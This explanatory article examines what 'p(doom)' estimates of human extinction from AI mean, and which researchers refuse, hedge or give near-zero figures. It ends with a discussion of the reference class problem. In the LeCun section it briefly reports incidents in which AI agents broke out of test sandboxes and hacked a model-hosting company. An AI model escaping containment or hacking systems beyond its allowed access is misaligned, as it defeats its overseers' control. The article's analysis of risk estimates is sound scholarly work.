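# AI researchers who decline to give a probability of human extinction from AI

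## What does a probability of human extinction from AI mean?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler appears to have coined the term in 2009, in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the dangers of AI. For years it was mostly an in-joke among the forum's readers and some AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and two of the field's pioneers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn publicly of the risks. Many researchers now give a p(doom) when an interviewer asks for one. Others say the risk is zero or close to it, and some say no meaningful number exists.

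The idea reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was right and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) carried both posts the next morning. Coxon's post had drawn over 150 million views by September 10, according to Fortune (2026). Earlier warnings from insiders had reached far smaller audiences. A comparable resignation post from OpenAI's Jan Leike in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

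Hubinger's sentence is more precise than most because it includes a number (more than 10%), an event (the death of all humans) and a deadline (about September 2036). GDN Online reported that Hubinger called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how later ones might kill everyone. The post included no calculation and did not indicate whether the figure allows for government intervention.

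The deadlines were also easy to mix up. Coxon had written about the end of the decade, Hubinger about the next ten years, and their colleague Samuel Marks about "the next few years". Marks also included "similarly bad outcomes" as well as extinction. Only Hubinger gave a number. A week later the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated Hubinger's figure as a greater than 10% chance of destruction by 2030, which combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 4% over the first four.

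### Frequency and credence

Some percentages report an observed frequency, such as the chance of dying in a plane crash, which Shendruk contrasts with p(doom). People have recorded flights and crashes for over a century, so anyone can divide the number of crashes by the number of flights. The earlier flights are the reference class, which is the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened.

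Other percentages report a credence, which is a degree of belief. A football fan who gives Arsenal a 20% chance of winning this season's Champions League means roughly that odds of four to one against Arsenal would be fair. The fan can't have counted how often Arsenal wins this season's competition, because it will happen only once. Past results may well inform the belief, but the number describes how strongly the fan holds it.

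*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, defines P(doom) as a subjective probability and notes that no standard method exists for arriving at one. Some people calculate theirs from other subjective probabilities. Bengio's figure of about 20%, from July 2023, rested partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI, or humans using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying the two gives at least 25%, so other considerations must have lowered his figure slightly. Showing the calculation lets critics dispute either input, but the result is still not a measurement, because both inputs are degrees of belief too.

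Some people hold these numbers more firmly than others, and the percentage alone doesn't show how firmly. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback, published a set of estimates in April 2023 and asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure. Christiano might answer the same question with 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Inside an AI company, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. A member of the public who hears "10%" from a head of safety probably thinks of something closer to an engineer's failure rate.

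Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and therefore meaningless. The description seems fair, since nobody has measured the risk, and a reader who takes Hubinger's figure for a statistic has misunderstood it. But calling it meaningless needs a further argument, because the football fan's 20% is also a hunch of sorts, and people understand it well enough to bet on it. Much of the disagreement between those who give numbers and those who refuse is over a harder question, whether a credence about extinction can be as well grounded as one about football.

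People want the number because it feeds into decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways in which AI might end civilization, sets out the usual formula:

$$E[L] = P(E)\,E[L \mid E]$$

Here *E* is the event and *L* is the loss, which is zero if the event does not happen. The expected loss is the probability of the event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety research. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of everyone alive. Someone who declines to give a probability cannot do this calculation in the ordinary way, but can still ask, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests, which precautions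 would work across a range of plausible conditions.

### Different events, different deadlines

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies prediction, found that many expert forecasts were too vague for anyone to hold the expert to account. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes his remedy as tying each forecast to something observable and giving it a deadline. Many of the best-known p(doom) figures lack one or both.

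When asked for a p(doom) in September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he hated the term and then put 25% on things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He didn't give a deadline or define "really, really badly". He put the other 75% on things going really, really well, which leaves no probability for a middling future and suggests that he was not describing carefully bounded events. On an earlier podcast, he gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", including through the actions of people, organizations and states. Shendruk nevertheless lists him at 10–25% in a table of probabilities of extinction.

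Hinton has used nearly the same figures for different events. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* cites his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades. In a 2025 television interview reported by TechSpot, he gave 10% to 20% as the chance that AI will eventually take control away from humans. People could lose control and still survive, so the match between the two figures needs an explanation.

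Surveys give respondents the same wording, but the event they describe can be broader than extinction. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), led by the research group AI Impacts, asked published AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents should therefore count outcomes in which humanity survives under the permanent rule of machines. This version of the question had no deadline and received 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Another version, with a 100-year limit, had the same median and a mean of 14.4%.

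*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how hard it is to compare answers when a question's wording changes. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered an adapted form of the ESPAI question, and their median before the event was in the 40–60% band, roughly ten times the researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap. But the organizers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, replaced free numerical answers with bands, and asked it more than two years later. The results don't show how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

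The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock, uses AI systems to forecast catastrophes. These include a fourth kind of event, the loss of 10% of the world's population. Harford reports that the systems put the chance of AI causing this at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

Some of these figures can be compared even though they describe different events, because an event cannot be more probable than a wider event that includes it. Extinction involves the death of more than 10% of humanity, and extinction by 2036 is also extinction by 2050. So anyone who accepts the Outlook's figure of under 5% by 2050 must also put extinction from AI by 2036 below 5%. Hubinger's figure for that is above 10%, which contradicts the Outlook's. Amodei and Hubinger, however, could hold identical views and still give figures of 25% and "more than 10%", because Amodei's event is wider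 and has no end date.

Christiano's 2023 estimates show how far apart the events can lie within a single person's beliefs:

| Event | Christiano's probability, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, from any cause | 20% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% |

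Even the estimates of mass death concern "most humans", which is less than extinction. Yet *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives Christiano's probability of human extinction from loss of control over AI as 50%. This appears to be his 46% probability of a ruined future, rounded and mislabeled as extinction. The closest figure in his list is 11%.

A probability also depends on the conditions attached to it. Christiano gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, and about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. He can sincerely hold both estimates, and a headline can use either. In September 2026, he said he expected a permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "without more robust alignment", meaning better methods of making AI act as its developers intend. To calculate an unconditional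 p(doom) from that statement, a reader would also need his probability that developers will build superintelligence without those methods.

### A number, a near-zero estimate or a refusal

A researcher asked for a p(doom) may give a number, as Hubinger has, or a range. Researchers may also give a near-zero estimate, which means saying they believe the probability is zero or negligible. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put the risk below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. Or they may refuse, saying explicitly that they cannot or will not assign a probability, with or without a reason.

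Declining to give a probability is different from giving one near zero, though it is easy to mistake a refusal for a polite near-zero estimate. LeCun's near-zero estimate commits him to being very confident about how AI will turn out. A person who declines has not expressed that confidence, and may be very worried or not worried at all.

Some answers are hard to classify. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% was "not unreasonable", then added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Because he accepted a figure, his answer is best treated as an estimate with a caveat. Three of the five experts in The Conversation's article answered "no" when asked whether AI poses an existential risk, which amounts to a near-zero estimate if they meant it literally. Shendruk's table lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at ">0%", which rules out only zero, so a reader can't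 tell whether he thinks the probability is 1% or 60%.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says he does not believe that agents built on language models can, on their own, become superintelligent and create an existential risk. This view concerns only one route to catastrophe. Newport gives no overall probability of extinction, but he hasn't declined to give one either, because he never says that he couldn't.

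Published comparisons of extinction estimates from AI experts and superforecasters include only people who gave numbers. Superforecasters are people selected for their record of accurate forecasts on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. In the best-known comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the AI experts gave higher probabilities of extinction than the superforecasters did. If the researchers who decline to give a number are more or less worried than their colleagues, the published figure for "AI experts" doesn't reflect that. Recording their refusals as 0% would not fix this, because it would attribute to them an estimate they never made.

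## Which AI researchers decline to give a number, and what do they say?

Well-known AI researchers seem to refuse outright to give a number fairly rarely, at least in public. More often they say something close to a refusal, such as that the risk is real but has no exact number, or that 10% sounds about right but nobody could know. Others criticize the case for worrying without saying how likely extinction is. These answers mean very different things, even though their wording can differ by only a word or two.

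### Refusals

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who criticize exaggerated claims about AI, give no probability of their own. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters have to make up a number because extinction from AI has no reference class and no reliable theory behind it. They propose to "cut the charade of quantification".

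They object to governments relying on such forecasts, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a reason, and a guess doesn't provide one. They don't object to the forecasts as an academic exercise, and they accept that companies may find them helpful. They also see nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. Their objection is empirical, so better evidence could in theory answer it, though they don't expect it to.

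Elsewhere in the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with forecasters on the website Metaculus, who give a 96% chance that machines will match human intelligence before 2040. The forecast defines "matching" by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they think is too weak a definition for the answer to matter much. So they accept odds on a question they consider well defined, but reject a probability of extinction that governments then act on.

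Several remarks suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards thinking the risk is low. They strongly disagree with the Statement on AI Risk, a 2023 open letter from the Center for AI Safety that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They suspect that even the superforecasters in the XPT, whose median estimate was 0.38% by 2100, may have greatly overestimated the danger, though they add that "we just can't know for sure". When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%, they replied that they would be comfortable using that term only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

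They would start to call somebody a techno-optimist at roughly 0.015%, which is a thousandth of 15%. They never say whether they would put the probability above or below that figure, so it isn't their own estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor do claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A commenter under the essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The objection has some force, but a person can know the direction of an effect without knowing the starting level. A doctor may be sure that smoking raises a patient's risk of a heart attack without knowing what the risk was before. Narayanan and Kapoor left their argument for the claim to a later essay.

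Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) at Google DeepMind, replied "I decline to answer that question" when an interviewer asked for his p(doom). *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the reply along with Nanda's two reasons. He wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and he thought the habit of asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes the numbers seem more important than they are.

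Nanda's wording suggests that he has an estimate but keeps it private, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone has an estimate worth using. An anonymous survey might therefore get a rough figure from Nanda, but it wouldn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, which is about the evidence. Some people refuse to fill in a questionnaire at all, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did with one on the future of AI.

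### An objection from someone who expects catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky is convinced that AI is dangerous. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares. On April 1, 2022, he announced, ostensibly as an April Fools' joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the announcement's opening: "It's obvious at this point that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem". Published lists of p(doom) figures put Yudkowsky above 95%.

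Yet Yudkowsky wishes people would stop using p(doom). In a thread on X that the LessWrong post reproduces, he complains that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates at parties for the arrival of advanced AI, and that just as they seemed to be listening, they invented p(doom) and traded that instead. He makes five objections to p(doom).

The first is that a useful probability of doom has to depend on what people do. His second is that people with the same number may have wildly different pictures of the world. A made-up case shows both problems. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 90% if companies keep racing and 10% if governments agree to a treaty, and gives the treaty a 25% chance. Her overall figure is

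$$0.75 \times 0.90 + 0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.70$$

Suppose Alice and Bob both report a p(doom) of 70%. Alice thinks a treaty would lower the risk, so she should campaign for one. Bob has no reason to, because he thinks the risk is the same with or without a treaty.

Yudkowsky's third objection concerns the way people hold such beliefs. He describes the numbers as "pretty rough log-odds" and says that forcing one's intuitions into those terms may do violence to one's own mind. He doesn't force his own. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

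$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, 50% is 0, about 91% is 1 and 99% is 2. Someone whose intuition is 1, give or take 1, could honestly report anything from 50% to 99%. A single percentage hides this vagueness, and a listener may well treat the difference between 85% and 95% as meaningful.

He also says that most people lack the elementary training to give such a number meaningfully. Part of that training is calibration, which means that things a person calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. He thinks people use p(doom) socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign" to signal identity, which makes it harder to think calmly about the underlying facts.

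Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Their answers reveal more about how they think the danger works, but may still depend on a probability. One commenter asked whether the policy would have to bring the chance of extinction down to 50%, 10%, 1% or 0%. Another found it odd that Yudkowsky objects to questions about the probability of an AI takeover when he has such strong opinions about it, and thought it unreasonable never to give a bottom line.

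One person replied that Yudkowsky was to blame for the fashion, because his "death with dignity" post had discussed humanity's chances in log-odds. He answered that the post was about fighting to change the odds and never tried to give an absolute number. He clearly thinks extinction is very likely, so treating his objection as a 0% would be wrong by nearly 100 percentage points. It is best recorded as a rejection of the format.

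### A risk above zero, without a figure

Sam Altman is an executive rather than a researcher, but he appears in most tables of p(doom). In an interview posted in October 2025, he described the risk as "big enough to take seriously". Around March 1, 2026, he wrote on X that he had "never known how to put an exact number on p(doom)". *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) reports that he also believes the chance of AI wiping out humanity is above zero.

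Altman's answer is hard to classify because of the word "exact." Many people who couldn't give an exact number could give a rough one, and his answer leaves open whether he has a range in mind.

In September 2026 Altman told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity is acceptable, and that he would have no problem letting down investors if OpenAI needed to pause or stop. The article gives figures for Elon Musk and Amodei but none for Altman. Taken literally, his two positions are hard to reconcile, because building the technology is already a gamble if the risk is above zero. Altman presumably means that the risk must be low enough, but it is difficult to say how low that is without a number or some substitute for one.

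Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on a podcast in February 2024 that the risk was above zero, without giving a number. He called it "worth researching really carefully".

Other researchers who are very uncertain have given a range. Leike, the safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, gave 10–90% in July 2023. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave 5–50% in October 2026, depending on the definition of doom. He counted every scenario in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role.

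Leike's range is wide, but it is much more informative than a refusal because it excludes anything below 10%, including LeCun's 0.01%. Altman's answer, by contrast, is compatible with both LeCun's figure and Yudkowsky's 95%.

Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, gave a number despite deep uncertainty. In October 2026 he put the probability at 50% if someone builds superintelligence, to express his personal uncertainty.

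### Hinton's 10%

Geoffrey Hinton has said for years that the risk is serious, but he has been less clear about what his numbers mean. In 2023, the year he left Google, he first gave a figure of about 10% for catastrophic consequences, and he raised it a year later. In a question-and-answer session with the evaluation group METR in June 2024, he said his independent impression was above 50%, but his all-things-considered estimate, which allows for the views of people who disagree with him, was 10–20%. Newspapers usually quote the lower figure.

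On September 9, 2026, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him about the warnings from Anthropic. This was the interview, quoted by Harford, in which he called 10% "not unreasonable". The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *"AI教父"辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), reports a further remark. Hinton said that it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%, and that nobody knew how to estimate it. (The same article credits Hubinger's "more than 10%" to Coxon.)

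These remarks are hard to reconcile, because someone with no idea of the probability would have no grounds for calling 1% foolish. Hinton seems to believe that the risk is well above 1% and that nobody can say how far above. That view is coherent, but it is still an estimate. He doubts any precise figure because human society has never dealt with a technology that might soon be more intelligent than people are.

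A month later Hinton went further in disowning the number, in reply to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang had said that he loved Hinton but hated his predictions, and that they had all been wrong. He also said that the extinction figure wasn't based on science or research, and that coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific. In an interview with *The Guardian*, which 凤凰网 covered in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton repeated the 10% to 20% for the coming decades, but said that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

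The comparison depends on the number more than Hinton admits. People get into cars despite a small chance of a fatal crash. They would refuse if the chance were 10% but wouldn't worry if it were one in a million, so the warning works only if his figure is roughly the right size. Huang is right that no measurement supports the figure, but offered no alternative estimate, and showing that a number is a guess doesn't show that it is too high.

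### Near-zero estimates

Yann LeCun is the best-known researcher with a near-zero estimate. News reports have attributed a figure of less than 0.01% to him since at least April 2024. That is at least 38 times lower than the superforecasters' median in the XPT, although only their estimate has a deadline, which is 2100.

In 2026, LeCun repeated the view without the number. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the article, the headline's "zero concerns" refers to a string of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said the agents were doing what people had asked, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers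 such incidents entirely preventable.

The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun, speaking in Seoul on October 12, called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI isn't intelligent enough to control humanity. He argued that outside mathematics and software development, current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. He also argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and rule over people. He said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft.

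LeCun's lack of worry is a feeling, and by itself it would be weak evidence of a probability. Combined with the earlier figure and the claim that a sudden takeover cannot happen, it seems enough to keep him in the near-zero group. But his reasons may not support a number as low as 0.01%. The limits of current models are weak evidence about later ones. Gradual progress makes a sudden takeover less likely, but people could also lose control gradually. He also makes an exception for mathematics and software, which is a large one because they make up most of AI research. If machines become very good at them first, progress elsewhere might not stay gradual.

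In December 2023 Grady Booch, a prominent American software engineer, gave an even lower estimate, comparing his p(doom) to the probability that all the oxygen in his room would spontaneously move to a corner and suffocate him. A room holds something like 10²⁶ oxygen molecules. If each is equally likely to be in either half, the chance that all of them are in the same half is about one in 2 to the power of 10²⁶. Booch's comparison is an extremely confident estimate, though he surely didn't mean it as a calculation.

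### Rejecting a scenario or an argument

Some critics are easy to mistake for members of the near-zero group. On September 10, 2026, two days after Coxon resigned, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*. Cooper, a television presenter, had just interviewed Coxon. Marcus wrote that neither his readers nor Cooper needed to worry about "that particular scenario".

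Marcus gave several reasons. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". He also says they aren't superintelligent yet, though he presumes they will be eventually. Even if machines had both the motive and the intelligence, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every human. Marcus says he has never seen anyone who warns of extinction address this with sophistication, and he found the attempt in Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak.

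This amounts to a near-zero estimate for extinction by 2030. It sets no upper limit on Marcus's estimate for 2050 or 2100, and his statement is compatible with superintelligent machines arriving later. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that on October 5, less than a month after that statement, Marcus warned that AI would kill people and that neither self-regulation by companies nor the White House's safety framework was enough.

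Michael I. Jordan is a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley. In an interview with Cerf (2026), published as *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he calls superintelligence a science-fiction term, though not an absurd one. In Jordan's summary, Hinton argues that researchers have worked out how the brain learns, that they can reproduce it in silicon and copy it as often as they like, and that the copies can pool what they learn until growth becomes exponential. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. Like LeCun, he blames the Hugging Face incident largely on bad engineering.

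Jordan is clearly unworried by this route to catastrophe, but showing that one argument for extinction fails doesn't settle how likely extinction is. Someone could reject every step of Hinton's reasoning and still fear, for example, that people will use AI to design a pathogen. Jordan's remarks are therefore neither a refusal to give a probability nor a near-zero estimate, so he is not in the table below, which covers statements about the likelihood of extinction.

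| Person | Field | Date | Words used | Kind of answer | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Computer science | 2024 | "far too unreliable to be useful for policy" | Refusal | No grounded method |
| Neel Nanda | Interpretability | c. 2025 | "I decline to answer that question" | Refusal | Low confidence; numbers get too much attention |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI alignment | c. 2025 | "some sort of weird astrological sign" | Rejects the format, expects catastrophe | Hides policies and models |
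| Sam Altman | Executive (OpenAI) | March 2026 | "never known how to put an exact number on p(doom)" | Above zero, no figure | – |
| Demis Hassabis | AI research (Google DeepMind) | February 2024 | "worth researching really carefully" | Above zero, no figure | – |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Neural networks | September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Estimate with a caveat | No precedent for the technology |
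| Yann LeCun | Deep learning | April 2024, October 2026 | Below 0.01%; not worried "at all" | Near-zero estimate | Gradual progress, preventable failures |
| Grady Booch | Software engineering | December 2023 | About 0% | Near-zero estimate | – |
| Marcus | Cognitive science | September 2026 | No need to worry about "that particular scenario" | Rejects extinction by 2030 | No convincing account of how |

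### Who has changed position since 2025?

LeCun's position seems unchanged. The incidents of summer 2026 alarmed many of his colleagues, but he took them as evidence of poor security.

Hinton's percentage has barely changed either, so it doesn't show how much his timeline has. According to 凤凰网, he said on *Newsnight* that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or fewer. As an illustration, if his 10% had applied to each of these periods in turn, with the same risk every year, the annual risk would have been about 0.26% over 40 years and about 1.05% over 10, four times as much. Hinton doesn't tie the percentage to the period so strictly, and in October he was again speaking of decades.

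Wright notes that Hubinger once put the chance of existential risk from AI at around 80%. Hubinger's figure of "more than 10%" in September 2026 doesn't necessarily mean he has sharply lowered his estimate. Existential risk usually includes outcomes that some humans survive, the new figure has a ten-year deadline, and "more than 10%" doesn't rule out 80%.

Altman has never given a figure, but what he is prepared to do has changed. Shontell reports that by September 2026 he was discussing a pact among AI companies to slow down while safety research caught up. A year earlier he had called the risk big enough to take seriously. Without a number, outsiders can't tell whether he raised his private estimate in between or responded to public alarm.

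Whether a researcher appears to decline also depends on what they say after their first reply. Amodei said that he hated the term p(doom) but then gave 25%. If a journalist had stopped him after the complaint, he might now be listed among those who refuse. Hinton said that nobody knew how to estimate the risk but still ruled out 1%. Nanda declined to give a figure and explained why.

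## Does extinction from AI lack a reference class?

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a probability because they think nobody could justify one to a skeptic. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), they list three possible bases for a forecast: similar past cases (induction), a trusted model of how the world works (deduction), and personal judgment. They think induction and deduction both fail here, and that relying on personal judgment only hides the need for one of the other two.

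### Past cases

Car insurers use induction to estimate the chance that a driver will crash. They look at past crashes among similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city, and then narrow the group by age or type of car. Nobody can prove that one grouping is the right one. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimate might vary by about 20% depending on the data the insurer picks, which is good enough for selling insurance.

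They place forecasts on a spectrum, according to how closely the process behind the future event resembles the processes behind past ones. Coin tosses are at the reliable end, followed by car crashes. Political events such as Grexit, Greece's possible departure from the euro, are closer to the unreliable end. No country had left the euro as of 2015, but Tetlock, whom they quote, says a forecaster could still treat Grexit as a failed negotiation, a country's withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

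Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much harder to find a reference class for extinction from AI than for Grexit. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, upheavals such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these provides evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the two things a forecaster most needs to know.

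### Theory, and the asteroid comparison

A good enough theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In "The Adventure of the Six Napoleons", Sherlock Holmes says before a stakeout that the chance of catching the suspect is exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, so he can calculate the chance by counting busts.

Narayanan and Kapoor think something similar works for only one extinction risk, asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and frequency falls with size in a regular way, so they can estimate how often larger impacts happen, even of sizes nobody has ever seen. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites one impact every 500,000 years for asteroids at least 1 kilometer wide and one every 6 million years for those at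 least 5 kilometers wide. The rate for the larger asteroids is equivalent to a chance of about 0.002% per century. Researchers use data from nuclear weapons tests to help calculate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin the world's harvests.

A regular pattern in past events isn't enough to make an extinction estimate trustworthy. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal gives an example from terrorism. Researchers had compiled over 13,000 attacks from a 50-year period and found that deadlier attacks were rarer in a regular way, much like larger asteroids. Extending their trend line to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The trend held over three orders of magnitude,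 and the calculation extends it over seven more. A slight bend in the line would make the answer a thousand times smaller, and its slope had already changed a lot within the 50 years studied. The asteroid estimate is more trustworthy mainly because asteroids of all sizes obey the same physics and their behavior doesn't change from one decade to the next.

Even for asteroids, the best example of a calculable extinction risk, part of the estimate is a judgment about human behavior. Astronomers can estimate how often a huge asteroid will head for Earth, but titotal points out that nobody can reliably estimate whether people would manage to deflect it.

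Estimating the risk from AI requires that kind of judgment from the start, because the main unknowns are technical progress and how people will govern it. Some forecasters have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming it will be about as much as the brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far less reliable than the asteroid model. The method also doesn't address whether people would keep control of human-level AI.

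### Judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor think that intuitions about extinction from AI have very little basis in real cases or sound models, even though people can often reason well without being able to explain how. They point to the XPT, whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts still put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or lower, and a quarter put it at 12% or higher. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation, such as that AI might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control, cool the planet so that computers could run faster, or look for resources in space and leave people alone.

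The way researchers ask the question can matter even more. titotal describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which college graduates, asked for a percentage, gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up survey, the researchers first mentioned that the chance of being killed by lightning is 1 in 300,000, then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Experts' answers may be steadier than the public's, but these graduates probably had no settled credence for either question to measure.

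The experts' disagreement is weaker evidence. If one person says 0.25% and another says 12%, at least one is badly wrong, but the other could be about right. An outsider would need a way to tell which, and a record of good forecasts on other subjects may not help much.

### An older problem

The English logician John Venn described the underlying difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). If John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, both statistics are correct and apply to him, so they can't determine whether he should go to Madeira.

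The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave a classic statement of the problem in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be Englishmen with consumption, provided enough cases had been recorded. The advice is hard to follow for AI because the narrowest class that seems to fit, machines more intelligent than people, has no members. Wider classes, such as all technologies or all species, have many members, but these become less relevant to AI as the class widens.

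Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem also arises for people who don't define probability as a frequency. Philosophers have usually treated it as a problem only for those who do. Theorists who define probability by counting equally possible outcomes get answers that depend on how they divide the outcomes up. Those who define it as the tendency of a setup to produce a result have to say which features of the setup count. If Hájek is right, a forecaster can't escape the problem by explaining that p(doom) is only a credence.

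If people who define probability as a degree of belief require beliefs to fit the evidence, they must say which evidence, and the reference class problem returns. They can avoid it by requiring only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, but then they give no reason to act on the resulting number. Hájek calls accounts of this second kind "no-theory" theories. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes the same complaint about medicine, where a doctor who calls a patient's probability a credence still doesn't know which objective facts ought to constrain it.

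Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The chance that Madeira will help Smith *given that he is English* and the chance *given that he has consumption* are both definite, and they don't contradict each other. But Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which one Smith should act on.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* applies the argument to p(doom). Extinction from AI could count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and no principle determines which description to use. The choice matters more when the resulting probabilities are further apart.

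### What different classes give

Species are an obvious first reference class. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, say a typical mammal species lasts one to two million years. A million years is 10,000 centuries, so if humans are typical and the risk is constant, the chance of extinction is roughly 0.01% per century.

Humanity's own record gives a check on this figure. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction each year is *μ*, the probability of surviving for *t* years is

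$$P(T \ge t) = e^{-\mu t}$$

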